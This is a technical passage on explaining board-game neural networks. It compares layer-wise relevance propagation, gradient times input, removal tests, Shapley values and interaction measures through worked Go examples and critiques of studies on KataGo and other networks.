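In the original two-stone network, the logit of 2 is the sum of $h_1$'s share, 3, and $h_2$'s share, −1. The value of $h_1$ is 1, made up of 2 from stone 1 and −1 from stone 2, so stone 1 receives 2 × 3 = +6 and stone 2 receives −1 × 3 = −3. The value of $h_2$ comes entirely from stone 2, which receives all of its −1 share. The totals are +6 for stone 1 and −4 for stone 2, which add up to the logit of 2.

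The intermediate steps also separate the −3 that stone 2 receives through $h_1$ from the −1 it receives through $h_2$. Montavon and colleagues call this filtering. In Burwick and Ewig's second position, where the network detects a diamond but predicts a cut, keeping only the relevance that passes through the diamond filter would estimate how much that filter contributes to the logit of the cut.

The epsilon rule adds a small number to the size of the denominator:

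$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k$$

where $z_k$ is the full sum in unit $k$, bias included. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the two stones score +5.19 and −3.46, and the remaining 0.27 of the logit disappears. The loss is greatest where contributions nearly cancel. A unit that receives +5 and −4.9 has a sum of 0.1, and an epsilon of 0.1 halves everything it passes down, whereas a unit with a sum of 10 loses only 1%. According to *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), a large epsilon tends to keep only the most salient parts of an explanation. In Go, it could dim a threat and the stone that answers it, if the two nearly balance in some hidden unit.

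The positive-only rule ignores negative weights:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}\, R_k, \qquad w^+ = \max(0, w)$$

The whole logit now goes to $h_1$ and from there to stone 1, so the scores are +2 and 0. Stone 2 looks irrelevant, although removing it would raise the logit from 2 to 6. Researchers use the rule because it gives stable maps. Samek, Arras and colleagues write in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that the positive and negative effects of single pixels are hard to identify in deep convolutional networks, and that favouring positive contributions helps. This loses little in a photograph, where a pixel has little meaning by itself, but it removes everything that counts against the move from a ranking of stones.

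Montavon and colleagues recommend another rule for when negative relevance is needed. It multiplies the positive shares by 2 and subtracts the negative shares once. In the two-stone network this gives +8 and −8, which add up to 0 instead of 2. The rule preserves the total only if a unit has both positive and negative inputs, and $h_2$ has no negative ones. The gamma rule is gentler. It multiplies every positive weight by $1 + \gamma$ and leaves the negative weights unchanged.

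Most applications use more than one rule, commonly the epsilon rule near the output and the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers. The table includes a simple version of this combination.

| Method | Stone 1 | Stone 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | +3 | −4 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | +6 | −4 | 2 |
| LRP, basic rule | +6 | −4 | 2 |
| LRP, epsilon rule with ε = 0.1 | +5.19 | −3.46 | 1.73 |
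| LRP, gamma rule with γ = 1 | +3.2 | −1.2 | 2 |
| LRP, basic rule at the output and positive-only below | +3 | −1 | 2 |
| LRP, positive-only rule throughout | +2 | 0 | 2 |

The combined version keeps the sign of stone 2's effect but shows only a quarter of its size, because it includes the part that passes through $h_2$ and misses the larger part, in which stone 2 weakens $h_1$.

### Conservation and biases

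Conservation means that the scores add up to the output. This is convenient because each stone's score is then a share of a known total, and the scores of a chain's stones can be added together. But conservation is weak evidence that the scores are right. In the two-stone network, giving the whole logit to stone 2 would also satisfy it. The removal scores in that network add up to −1, but they don't need to add up to the output because each describes a different altered board.

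Biases also receive part of the total score. In the version of $h_1$ with a threshold, the logit is 0.5. The basic rule gives the stones +6 and −4 as before and gives the bias −1.5, which is not passed back further because a bias has no inputs. A Go network has biases in every layer, so the stones' scores can add up to a number quite different from the logit.

One alternative is to leave the biases out of the denominators. The stones then score +3 and −2.5, which add up to 0.5 and happen to match the integrated gradients. But these scores include shares of constants that the network adds on any board. Montavon and colleagues suggest preventing this by training the network with zero or negative biases. They also advise against using many fully connected layers, which tend to spread relevance over too many units. Burwick and Ewig's network ends in a fully connected layer.

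A policy network's logit is a questionable total to divide among the stones. If the output bias of every move falls by 10, all the probabilities stay the same, but the example's logit falls from 2 to −8. The basic rule assigns the −10 to the bias and leaves the stones' scores at +6 and −4. The positive-only rule assigns the whole −8 to stone 1, so the only supporting stone now appears to oppose the move.

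### When the basic rule is just the gradient

The basic rule and gradient times input gave the same scores in the example, and they do so in any network made only of weighted sums, biases and ReLUs. Suppose that in some layer the relevance of each unit equals its value times the logit's gradient, $R_k = a_k g_k$. This is true at the output, where the gradient is 1. The value of an active unit equals the sum in the denominator of the basic rule, so the two cancel:

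$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k}\, a_k g_k = a_j \sum_k w_{jk}\, g_k$$

The sum includes only active units, since inactive ones have zero relevance. By the chain rule, $\sum_k w_{jk} g_k$ is the gradient with respect to $a_j$, so the same relation holds one layer down and at each layer below that, down to the input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) reports this equivalence and notes that it holds only if the calculation includes the bias terms.

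For a ReLU policy network, then, basic LRP adds no information beyond gradient times input. Gradient times input is also easier to compute. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that it involves no division, so it needs no epsilon to keep denominators away from zero. Using a moderate epsilon in LRP may not change the scores much either. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used an epsilon of 0.1 in a ReLU network and obtained scores that resembled gradient times input but were smoother.

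The two methods give different scores if the network uses other activation functions. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that LRP with a negligible epsilon replaces the slope of each function with the ratio of its output to its input. The difference is large for a value network that ends with tanh, which keeps its estimate between −1 and 1. If the input to tanh is 3, the output is 0.995, the slope is 0.01 and the ratio is 0.33. Gradient scores would almost vanish in such a clearly won position, while LRP would still distribute the full 0.995.

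### Setting a move against its rivals

LRP from one move's logit gives credit to stones that raise every move's logit equally. Removal scores do the same when the tester records only that move's logit. In the chess position in lczerolens' guide, for example, the three highest logits are 10.60, 10.55 and 10.30. LRP for the first choice would distribute the full 10.60, although that move is only about 4% more probable than the second.

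Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, address this by starting the backward pass from all the outputs at once. The target move $t$ and each rival $n$ begin with the derivative of the target's probability with respect to their logits:

$$R_t = p_t(1 - p_t), \qquad R_n = -p_t\,p_n$$

These values add up to zero. In the three-move example with logits 2, 1 and 0, move $a$ starts with +0.223, $b$ with −0.163 and $c$ with −0.060, so $b$, the strongest rival, receives most of the penalty. An earlier method, contrastive LRP, divides the penalty equally. On a Go board, it would give each of the 360 other points 1/360 of the penalty, including points where no one would play.

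In photographs with several objects, Iwana and colleagues' method isolated the target object better than contrastive LRP did. It did poorly when the target was a minor part of the picture, because the penalties from other objects outweighed the target's relevance. It might do poorly on an unlikely Go move for the same reason.

Despite its name, softmax-gradient LRP does not compute the gradient of the probability, and its scores can have the wrong sign. Suppose one stone adds 1 to the logit of $a$ and another adds 1 to the logits of both $a$ and $b$, so the logits of $a$, $b$ and a third move are 2, 1 and 0. Removing the shared stone lowers the probability of $a$ from 0.665 to 0.576, so that stone supports $a$. The method starts with scores of +0.223 at the output for $a$ and −0.163 at the output for $b$. It splits the +0.223 equally between the two stones but assigns all of the −0.163 to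 the shared stone, which ends up with −0.051. Iwana and colleagues then set negative scores to zero, so the map would show no effect for that stone.

The fault arises because LRP passes on shares regardless of how large a logit is. Multiplying each starting value by its move's logit and using the basic rule corrects this. The shared stone then scores +0.060 and the other +0.223, the same as gradient times input for the probability. The removal scores for the same two stones are +0.089 and +0.243.

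### LRP on board-game networks

No published study appears to have applied LRP to a Go policy network. The nearest example is a blog post, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2024), which applies it to an AlphaZero-style network for Othello and describes its experiments as shallow and illustrative. The post uses the positive-only rule for convolutional layers and the epsilon rule for the others, and starts from the network's pre-softmax outputs.

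The author wanted scores for empty squares, which the usual rules set to zero, so the post uses the flat rule for the first layer. This rule gives every input to a unit an equal share. The resulting value map for one position was brightest around the best move a search had found. But the same rules also produced a map for an empty board, so some of the pattern came from the network's biases and the flat rule itself. When the positive-only rule replaced the flat rule in the first layer, the value map was still concentrated around that move, though the author warns that this may be only a correlation. The policy map was harder to interpret.

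The three-point version of the small network shows how much the scores depend on the first-layer rule. In each row, the basic rule first assigns +3 to $h_1$ and −1 to $h_2$.

| First-layer rule | Stone 1 | Stone 2 | Empty point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | +6 | −4 | 0 |
| Flat | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| Squared weights | +2 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Pixel rule, for inputs from 0 to 1 | +2 | −1 | +1 |

The flat rule ignores both the stones and the weights. In a convolutional layer it spreads relevance evenly over each filter's patch, so it can show which region matters but not which stone. The squared-weight rule uses the weights but not the stones. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the squared-weight rule in the first layer of networks that play from images, where a value of zero is just a dark pixel. The pixel rule's scores for empty points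 are meaningful in Go, because an empty point gets relevance for not holding a stone that would have hurt the move. That may interest a player, but it leaves less relevance for the stones themselves.

The Othello post also reports that testing the maps by corrupting the highest-scored squares one after another didn't work because so much of the input is zero.

Transformers, which KataGo now uses, need an additional rule. In these networks, each point receives values from other points, multiplied by attention weights that the network computes from the position. Both the values and the weights depend on the stones, so gradient times input counts each product twice. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the product is 2, but the method assigns 2 to the weight and another 2 to the value. An LRP rule can restore the total by treating the weight as fixed, but the stones that influenced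 the weight then receive no relevance for that effect.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a method intended to avoid the work of writing such rules for each new design. The method applies LRP to the individual operations that software such as PyTorch already records for computing gradients, so it doesn't need separate code for every type of layer. This should make LRP practical for a Go transformer, although the rule chosen for products would still affect the scores.

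Attention weights are easier to display than backward scores. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) shows them for a 19 × 19 Go network. In one position, three black stones can escape through a sequence of moves that ends at a distant fourth black stone, and the weights for the point where the sequence starts are high on all four stones. This pattern makes sense to a player. However, attention weights have no sign and aren't tied to any particular move. A high weight shows that one layer drew information from a stone, but later layers may have used that information to support the move, to oppose it, or not at all.

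## Stones that matter only in combination

Removal tests and backward scores usually give each stone one number. That number can mislead when either of two stones can produce the same effect on the prediction alone, or when the effect requires both.

Suppose a white chain has one liberty left and the network predicts that White will extend it. Black can capture the chain in a ladder unless White has a stone in the ladder's path, and White has two there. For simplicity, let the network's output for the extension be 1 if the chain escapes and 0 if it doesn't. Removing either stone leaves the other to block the ladder, so the output stays at 1 and each stone scores 0. Removing both lowers the output to 0, so the pair scores 1. A map of single-stone scores would show both stones as irrelevant, although the move depends on at least one of them being there.

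In another position, the predicted move is for Black to capture a surrounded white chain. The chain has two ways out, and a black stone blocks each one. Removing either stone, or both, lets the chain escape and lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each stone scores 1 and so does the pair. The two individual scores add up to 2, twice the output they are supposed to explain.

Backward scores can have the same fault. A ReLU network could compute the outputs for the ladder and the blockade as

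$$1-\max(0,\ 1-s_1-s_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max(0,\ s_1+s_2-1)$$

With both stones present, gradient times input gives the ladder stones 0 each and the blocking stones 1 each, exactly as removal does.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper in game theory on how to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the participants. Applied to a board, it starts with none of the stones, adds them one at a time in some order, and records how much the output changes when stone $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ stones and $v(S)$ is the output when only the stones in $S$ are on the board, then

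$$\phi(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the stones in $S$ come before stone $i$.

In the ladder, whichever stone is added first raises the output by 1, and the other adds nothing. Each is first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half. In the blockade, the stone added second raises the output by 1, so each value is again one half. Shapley values always add up to the output with all the stones minus the output with none.

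This division is fair, but it gives a stone the same score of one half in two opposite situations, the ladder and the blockade. Removing the stone produces a change of 0 in the ladder and 1 in the blockade.

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) scores individual chess pieces this way. It uses SHAP, a set of tools for estimating Shapley values, to divide Stockfish's evaluation of a position among the pieces. Spinnato converted the evaluation into White's probability of winning and kept both kings on every board. When a removal made the position illegal, he gave the turn to the other side, and if it was still illegal, he counted it as a draw. Stockfish searched up to 10,000 altered positions for 0.1 seconds each, so one explanation could take about 17 minutes.

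Some of the results match what players would expect. A white rook with open lines scored 0.56, while a black rook hemmed in by pawns scored only 0.32 for Black. In another position, which is harder to interpret, Black is completely winning, yet a white pawn on f4 counts in Black's favour. This is because White could give checkmate on several of the altered boards if the pawn were gone. Other pieces are missing from those boards too, so the score doesn't mean that removing the pawn from the actual position would save White. Spinnato warns that a SHAP value is an average over many boards and not the effect of removing the piece.

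### Interactions

To distinguish the ladder from the blockade, one needs a number for the pair as well as one for each stone. The interaction of a set $S$ is the part of the output that appears only when all its stones are present, after subtracting everything that smaller sets already produce:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

For two stones this is $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)$.

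| | Ladder: either stone suffices | Blockade: both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither stone | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one stone | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both stones | 1 | 1 |
| Removal score of each stone | 0 | 1 |
| Removal score of the pair | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each stone | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction of each stone alone | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction of the pair | −1 | +1 |

Stones that support the move can still have a negative interaction. The ladder stones both support it, and their interaction of −1 corrects for counting the same benefit twice.

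The interactions of all the sets contained in $T$ add up to $v(T)$, so they contain enough information to reconstruct the output on every reduced board. They also show how the two kinds of single-stone score are related:

$$v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\}) = \sum_{S \ni i} I(S), \qquad \phi(i) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I(S)}{|S|}$$

A stone's removal score includes the full amount of every interaction the stone takes part in, whereas Shapley values split each interaction equally among its stones. The two scores are identical if no interaction involves more than one stone.

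### How many boards it takes

Computing every interaction among $n$ stones requires the network's output for all $2^n$ combinations of those stones. Ten stones require 1,024 boards, which would take 1.2 seconds at the speed of Maddison and colleagues' network. Twenty stones would take about 20 minutes, and a mid-game board with 65 stones would take more than a billion years.

Sampling can estimate Shapley values in a practical amount of time. The program adds the stones one by one in a random order, records the change each stone makes, and repeats this with new orders until each stone's average stabilizes. With 65 stones, each order needs 64 boards between the empty one and the full one, so 1,000 orders take about 75 seconds. If the change a stone makes has a standard deviation of 0.1 from order to order, its average over 1,000 orders is accurate to about 0.003. Researchers have used this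 kind of sampling on a Connect Four network.

Interactions of large sets are harder to estimate because small errors add up. If the errors are independent, the variance of $I(S)$ is the sum of the variances of all the outputs in its formula (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2023, *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*). If every output has a typical error of 0.05, the interaction of a pair has a typical error of 0.1, and the interaction of ten stones has a typical error of 1.6.

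Testing pairs on the nearly full board is a useful compromise:

$$v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\}) - v(N\setminus\{j\}) + v(N\setminus\{i,j\})$$

This is the sum of all interactions that include both stones. It is −1 for the ladder and +1 for the blockade. Testing all 2,080 pairs among 65 stones takes about 2.5 seconds and 2,146 boards, including the full board and the single removals. These boards also stay close to the real position, since they lack at most two stones, whereas a typical board in the Shapley average lacks half of them. But the pair test would miss the ladder stones if White had a third stone in the path.

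### Interactions in KataGo's value network

Zhou and colleagues computed interactions for KataGo's value network, with the log-odds of White winning as the output. They had KataGo play a game against itself, took a position from that game, chose five white and five black stones, and left every other stone in place as background.

They also added OR interactions, whose effect appears when any stone in the set is present. The formula for $I(S)$ describes AND interactions, whose effect appears only when every stone in the set is present. Representing the ladder takes three AND terms, +1, +1 and −1, or a single OR term of +1. Ten interchangeable stones would need 1,023 AND interactions but only one OR interaction.

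Nothing in the network labels an effect as AND or OR. The method divides each output into two parts,

$$v_{\text{and}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}v(T) + p_T, \qquad v_{\text{or}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}v(T) - p_T$$

and chooses the numbers $p_T$ that make the absolute values of all the interactions add up to as little as possible. For the ladder, that sum is 3 with AND interactions and 1 with an OR interaction, so the method chooses OR. For the blockade it chooses AND. It also permits small adjustments to the outputs, which stand for noise.

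With ten stones there are 1,023 possible interactions of each type. Zhou and colleagues found that 80 to 85% had negligible effects, and that about 100 to 250 interactions were usually enough to account for a position. The number is small partly because the fitting method searches for the sparsest description available. They also report that the interactions closely reproduced the network's output on all the reduced boards. However, the printed formula for that comparison adds up every interaction, not just the large ones. If the comparison was computed that way, the close agreement largely follows from the algebra.

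Many interactions involved a large number of stones. Zhou and colleagues traced this to how the value network responds to unequal stone counts. As one side gains more stones than the other, its estimated advantage grows at first and then levels off, probably because KataGo rarely trained on such lopsided boards. This levelling off alone creates interactions. If each of three white stones is worth 1 but the advantage stops rising at 2, the set of three has an interaction of −1 whatever shape the stones form.

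To correct for this, they subtracted a separate constant for each difference in stone count. Each constant began as the average advantage on boards with that difference, and the program then adjusted the constants to make the interactions sparser. After the correction, large sets of stones had much weaker interactions, and across 50 positions more than 90% of all interactions were small.

The correction also changes what the signs mean. Suppose White's log-odds fall by 2 on average when one white stone is missing. If removing a particular white stone lowers them by 1.5, its corrected score is −0.5. The stone still helps White, but less than the average white stone does.

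### One number for a shape

A list of 100 or more interactions is too long to learn from, so Zhou and colleagues looked for groups of stones that occurred together in many of them, and gave each group, or coalition, a single number. They took the formula from an early version of a companion paper, by Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*. The attribution of a coalition $C$ is

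$$\varphi(C) = \sum_{S \supseteq C} \frac{|C|}{|S|}\,\big[I_{\text{and}}(S) + I_{\text{or}}(S)\big]$$

So a coalition of three stones receives three fifths of every five-stone interaction that includes all three. For a single stone, the formula gives the stone's Shapley value.

The formula ignores every interaction that includes only some of the coalition's stones. Zheng and colleagues prove that these interactions account for the entire gap between a coalition's attribution and the sum of its stones' Shapley values. The gap can be large. If two stones each independently add 1 to White's advantage, the pair has an attribution of 0, but removing both lowers that advantage by 2.

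In one position, the attribution of a coalition fell when Zhou and colleagues included another white stone, and they concluded that the extra stone was a low-value move. The Go players agreed, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the attributions. Suppose two white stones jointly add 1 and a third adds 5 by itself. The pair has an attribution of 1 and the set of three has an attribution of 0, although the third stone is by far the most valuable.

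The attribution also depends on how the method divides effects between AND and OR interactions. The pair of ladder stones has an attribution of +1 if the effect is described as an OR interaction, but −1 if it is described as AND interactions. Shapley values are the same under either description. Searching for the sparsest description determines which one to use in this simple case, but in a real position two descriptions could be almost equally sparse and give the same shape opposite signs.

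Zhou and colleagues selected 50 coalitions with guidance from professional players and compared the attributions with the players' understanding of the positions. The two matched in several cases. In one, a coalition that included a white stone protecting four others had a higher attribution than the same coalition with that stone replaced by a less useful white one.

Other cases made no sense to the players. In one position, a three-stone coalition had an attribution of +1.00, in favour of White, and another sharing two of its stones had −1.15. In a different game, changing one stone in a set of four moved the attribution from +1.34 to −1.71. These effects are large, since a change of 1.71 in log-odds multiplies or divides the odds of winning by about 5.5. Elsewhere the attributions implied that a black stone was a low-value move, but the players considered it valuable.

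Zhou and colleagues present the puzzling patterns as possible new knowledge about Go, but the method could also have produced them. The attributions come partly from boards that lack most of the ten stones, leave out effects that involve only part of a shape, and are computed after a correction that can reverse a stone's sign. One test would be to remove the shape from the full board and see whether White's chances change in the direction its attribution implies. The professional players were among the paper's authors, so they weren't independent judges.

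Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with positions that KataGo reached after playing 40 moves against itself. This time professional players chose the ten stones, again five of each colour, and the rest of the board stayed fixed. Some coalitions were classical shapes that the players marked, and others came from the network's strongest interactions. Five expert players then compared the results with their own intuition. The researchers followed the experts' advice to leave out coalitions of more than six stones, which often had negligible effects and probably reflected noise.

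Some of the patterns again contradicted human intuition. Zheng and colleagues suggest that players judge a shape by reading a few moves ahead, while the value network has learned regularities from far more games. The experts said they had learned something from the patterns, but an improvement in their play or in their predictions of KataGo's evaluation would be better evidence of this. In the paper, the correction for stone counts also has a plus sign where Zhou and colleagues have a minus. This is probably a misprint, and as printed the correction would double the average effect of an imbalance instead of removing it.

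The companion paper also contains a useful check on whether a network treats a group of stones as a unit at all:

$$Q(C) = \frac{\sum_{S\supseteq C} \frac{|C|}{|S|}\big(|I_{\text{and}}(S)| + |I_{\text{or}}(S)|\big)}{\sum_{S\cap C\neq\emptyset} \frac{|S\cap C|}{|S|}\big(|I_{\text{and}}(S)| + |I_{\text{or}}(S)|\big)}$$

$Q$ is 1 if every interaction that touches the coalition includes all of it, and 0 if none does. Zheng and colleagues tested it on networks they had trained to compute functions with known interactions. $Q$ averaged 0.95 for true units, 0.01 for sets that never acted as a unit, and 0.59 for mixed cases. In the example with three white stones, $Q$ is 1 for the pair and 0 for the set of three, which would have been a reason not to compare their attributions.

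### Stones that work with a new move

In *Explaining AlphaGo*, Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019) examined which stones already on the board help determine a new stone's effect on the value estimate. They studied the value network of ELF OpenGo, an open-source implementation of AlphaGo Zero, and took its output before the final sigmoid, which converts that output into a probability.

To find the region that mattered, the method used student networks, which were smaller-input copies trained to reproduce the original network's value estimate from part of the board. Four students covered overlapping 13 × 13 regions at the corners, and nine covered overlapping 10 × 10 regions. Another network learned how much weight to give each student, so that the weighted changes in their outputs would match the change in the original network's output when the new stone appeared. The method then selected the 10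 × 10 region and the 13 × 13 region that contributed most to the change.

Ling and colleagues scored individual stones by combining a removal test with a backward pass. They compared each hidden unit's response with and without the new stone, and gave more weight to units whose response had changed by a large proportion. They then passed those weighted contributions back to the input with a rule similar to LRP. To make the final map, they added the results from the two selected students and the original value network.

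In one position, the map highlighted a black stone that could join the new one to escape from White, and a white stone that the new move threatened to capture. The map shows only the size of each score, not its sign. Ling and colleagues explain that the sign is ambiguous, because a white stone can count in Black's favour if it is badly placed and White has wasted a move on it.

Players of 4 dan rank marked how strongly each stone was connected with the new move. The maps had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.3633 with the players' marks, where 1 is a perfect match. If this is the usual version of the measure for weighted scores, a little over half of the total weight fell on the same stones. The players also rated the maps 3.7 out of 5 on average, between "acceptable" and "good". These results are hard to judge because there is no comparison with a simple alternative, such as scoring stones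 by their distance from the new move.

The pair test measures the same thing more directly. For each existing stone, it measures how much the new stone's effect changes when the existing stone is removed. For a position with 65 stones, including the new one, this takes 130 boards and needs no student networks. It would also detect a distant ladder stone outside the selected regions.

### Chains as the unit

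Players rarely think about the stones in a solid chain separately. Deleting a whole chain leaves a board much like the one after a capture, whereas deleting one stone can split the chain into pieces that may never have existed. Treating each chain as one unit also reduces the number of units, so the exact calculation is possible on more boards.

However, the scores depend on whether stones are scored individually or as chains. Suppose a move's output is 1 if a two-stone chain and one separate stone are all present, and 0 otherwise. If the stones are scored individually, each has a Shapley value of one third, so the chain's total is two thirds. If the chain is scored as a single unit, the chain and the separate stone get one half each. Neither division is wrong, but anyone presenting a ranking should say which units it uses.

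Chains also don't always match the shapes players care about. The diamond in Burwick and Ewig's positions, for example, consists of four chains. In a chain that runs along half the board, the stones at one end may support a move while those at the other end are irrelevant to it. Deleting such a chain also opens many points for play and greatly changes the balance of stones.

One way to find chains that belong together is to see which of them respond to the same changes on the board. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, did this with KataGo's ownership map, which predicts who will control each point. They added a stone for the player to move at a random empty point and measured the shift $\Delta_i$ in the average ownership of each chain's liberties. After repeating this many times, they computed the strength of the link between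 two chains as

$$w(i,j) = e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\;\big|\overline{\Delta_i\Delta_j}\big|\;\frac{1}{19\sqrt{l_i\,l_j}}, \qquad L_0 = \sqrt{m/\pi}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the shortest distance between the chains, $l_i$ and $l_j$ are their numbers of liberties, $m$ is the number of legal moves, and the bar denotes an average. A similar formula links chains to contested empty areas.

Adding a stone avoids the gaps that removal creates, and the product $\Delta_i\Delta_j$ is large only when the same new stone affects both chains. But much of the link's strength comes from the formula rather than from KataGo. With 296 legal moves, the distance factor is 0.90 for adjacent chains and 0.36 for chains ten steps apart, even if their ownership shifts equally. The link is also half as strong when both chains have four liberties instead of two.

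Two chains can also have a strong link without interacting in the sense of $I(S)$. A new black stone between two white chains could weaken each for a separate reason, and their ownership would shift together even if neither chain affected the other. This matters less for Cerioli and colleagues, who use the links to measure tension across the whole board. When explaining a move, one could use the average $\overline{\Delta_i\Delta_j}$, without the other factors, to choose which chains to remove together.

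### From a value estimate to one predicted move

The chess study explains the evaluation of a whole position, and the Go studies explain White's advantage, the change in that advantage after a new move, or predicted ownership. None explains why a policy network gives a particular move a high probability. The formulas for Shapley values and interactions can do so if $v(T)$ is defined as an output for that move when only the stones in $T$ and the background are on the board.

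The output needs to be on a suitable scale, because measuring it in probability can create interactions that are absent in log-odds. Suppose two stones each add 2 to a move's log-odds, whether or not the other is present. Their interaction is zero in log-odds, but in probability it is +0.28 if the log-odds without either stone are −4, and −0.28 if they are 0. The stones would therefore look jointly necessary for an unlikely move and partly interchangeable for a more likely one.

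Even log-odds can contain interactions that come from rival moves. In the earlier three-move example, Black's attack has a probability of 0.665, and its main rival is a move that defends a black group. Suppose two white stones threaten that group, and either is enough to make the defence urgent. Removing one doesn't change the attack's probability, but removing both raises it to 0.787. Each stone has a removal score of 0 but a Shapley value of −0.061, so removing stones one at a time would not show that these two oppose the attack. The difference between the attack's logit and an unrelated move's logit would exclude this effect.

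The tester must also measure the same thing on all 1,024 boards. The same player must be on move throughout, which rules out Spinnato's remedy of switching the turn. The tester should exclude the ten stones' points from the softmax on every board, even where the stones have been removed. If the predicted move becomes illegal on some boards, the tester can use its raw logit there, though the network may have had little training on such cases. The correction for stone counts would need a new test, because a shortage of white stones affects a policy network differently from an estimate of who will win.

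The Shapley values then divide the difference between the real board and the board with only the background. If the background already supports the move strongly, there may be little left to divide. A background stone can also hide the importance of a chosen one. For example, if only one of the two ladder stones is among the ten, its Shapley value and all its interactions are zero. Picking the ten stones with the highest removal scores is a poor method because it tends to leave out stones that can replace each other. Testing pairs across the whole board first would find many of these stones.

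The calculation takes little compute for small shapes. In Burwick and Ewig's position B, where the network predicts a cut instead of an attack on the white diamond, 16 boards would give every interaction among the diamond's four stones. These interactions would show whether the stones scored low because the diamond had little effect on the cut or because each stone could substitute for the others. Another 16 boards would do the same for the four stones with the highest scores. Burwick and Ewig call those four stones a shape, but removing one stone at a time can't show whether the network responds to the shape or to four separate stones that each make the cut more likely.

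## How far backward scores and removal tests agree

For a single move, a backward pass takes less computing than removing the stones one by one, but it can't always replace the removal tests because the two methods agree only under some conditions. They can even give the same stone opposite signs.

### When the scores must be equal

Let $f(s)$ be the move's output when one stone's entry is $s$ and all the other stones stay in place, where $s = 0$ is an empty point and $s = 1$ is the stone. The removal score is $f(1) - f(0)$, the average slope of $f$ between $s = 0$ and $s = 1$. Gradient times input is $f'(1)$, the slope at $s = 1$. The two scores are equal if $f$ is a straight line.

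A linear output, $f = b + \sum_i w_i s_i$, meets this condition for every stone, and both scores equal $w_i$. A ReLU network meets it if the same hidden units are active on both boards, because the same weighted sum produces both outputs. An output that contains a product, such as $s_1 s_2$, also meets it, because it is linear in each entry separately. The two scores can therefore agree even when stones interact, although both can miss stones that substitute for each other.

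The scores can part when a unit switches on or off between the two boards. In Burwick and Ewig's network, a stone at the centre of the board can change the values of 24,976 hidden units, so some of them will almost certainly switch. The effects of many small switches may cancel out, but a single large one can reverse a sign, as in this example:

$$f(s) = 2s - 3\max(0,\ s - 0.5)$$

As the stone fades in, the output rises from 0 to 1 at the halfway point, then falls to 0.5. Removing the stone lowers the output from 0.5 to 0, so its removal score is +0.5. The slope at $s = 1$ is $2 - 3 = -1$, so gradient times input marks the stone as opposing the move. The disagreement comes from the peak at half a stone, an input that never occurs in Go.

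The basic LRP rule also gives −1 and assigns the remaining +1.5 to the bias. If the rule leaves the bias out of the denominator, the stone receives $2 - 1.5 = +0.5$. Integrated gradients also give +0.5, but only because the example has one stone, so fading in the whole board is the same as restoring that stone. On a real board, integrated gradients fade in all the stones together, so their scores can differ from removal scores. Fading out just one stone would always reproduce its removal score, but would take several backward passes instead of one extra run.

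Softmax can give the removal score and the gradient opposite signs even if every logit is linear. In the three-move example with logits 2, 1 and 0, suppose that removing a stone lowers the logit of $a$ by 1 and that of its rival $b$ by 1.8. The probability of $a$ falls from 0.665 to 0.652, so the stone supports $a$ with a removal score of +0.013. The gradient of the same probability is −0.070. When the stone is fully present, $b$ is probable enough that raising its logit further lowers the probability of $a$ by more than the rise in $a$'s own logit increases it. When the stone's input is near zero, $b$ is less probable and the direct gain to $a$ is larger. Comparing the two methods on the difference between two logits avoids this complication.

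### Measures of agreement

Researchers can compare two sets of scores in several ways, and the choice matters. Suppose that two methods score the same five stones for one move:

| Stone | Removal score | Backward score |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | +1.2 |
| B | +0.12 | +0.3 |
| C | +0.02 | +0.5 |
| D | −0.01 | +0.1 |
| E | −0.20 | +0.9 |

Rank correlation ignores the units and compares only the order. If $d_i$ is the difference between stone $i$'s two ranks, and no scores are tied, Spearman's version is

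$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the scores in the table, it is 0.30. Three of the five stones have the same sign under both methods. The top two stones are A and B by removal and A and E by the backward score, so the overlap is one half.

The result is very different when the signs are ignored. The rank correlation between absolute values is 0.90, and both methods rank A and E highest, even though they disagree on whether E supports or opposes the move.

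Stones with little effect can also distort these measures. If 50 of 65 stones barely affect the move, the rank correlation depends mostly on how the methods order those 50, and their signs may be close to random. Counting signs only for stones whose removal has a clear effect helps. The overlap of the top stones avoids this distortion but should be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which averages 8% for two random choices of five stones from 65.

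### Curves that remove stones in order

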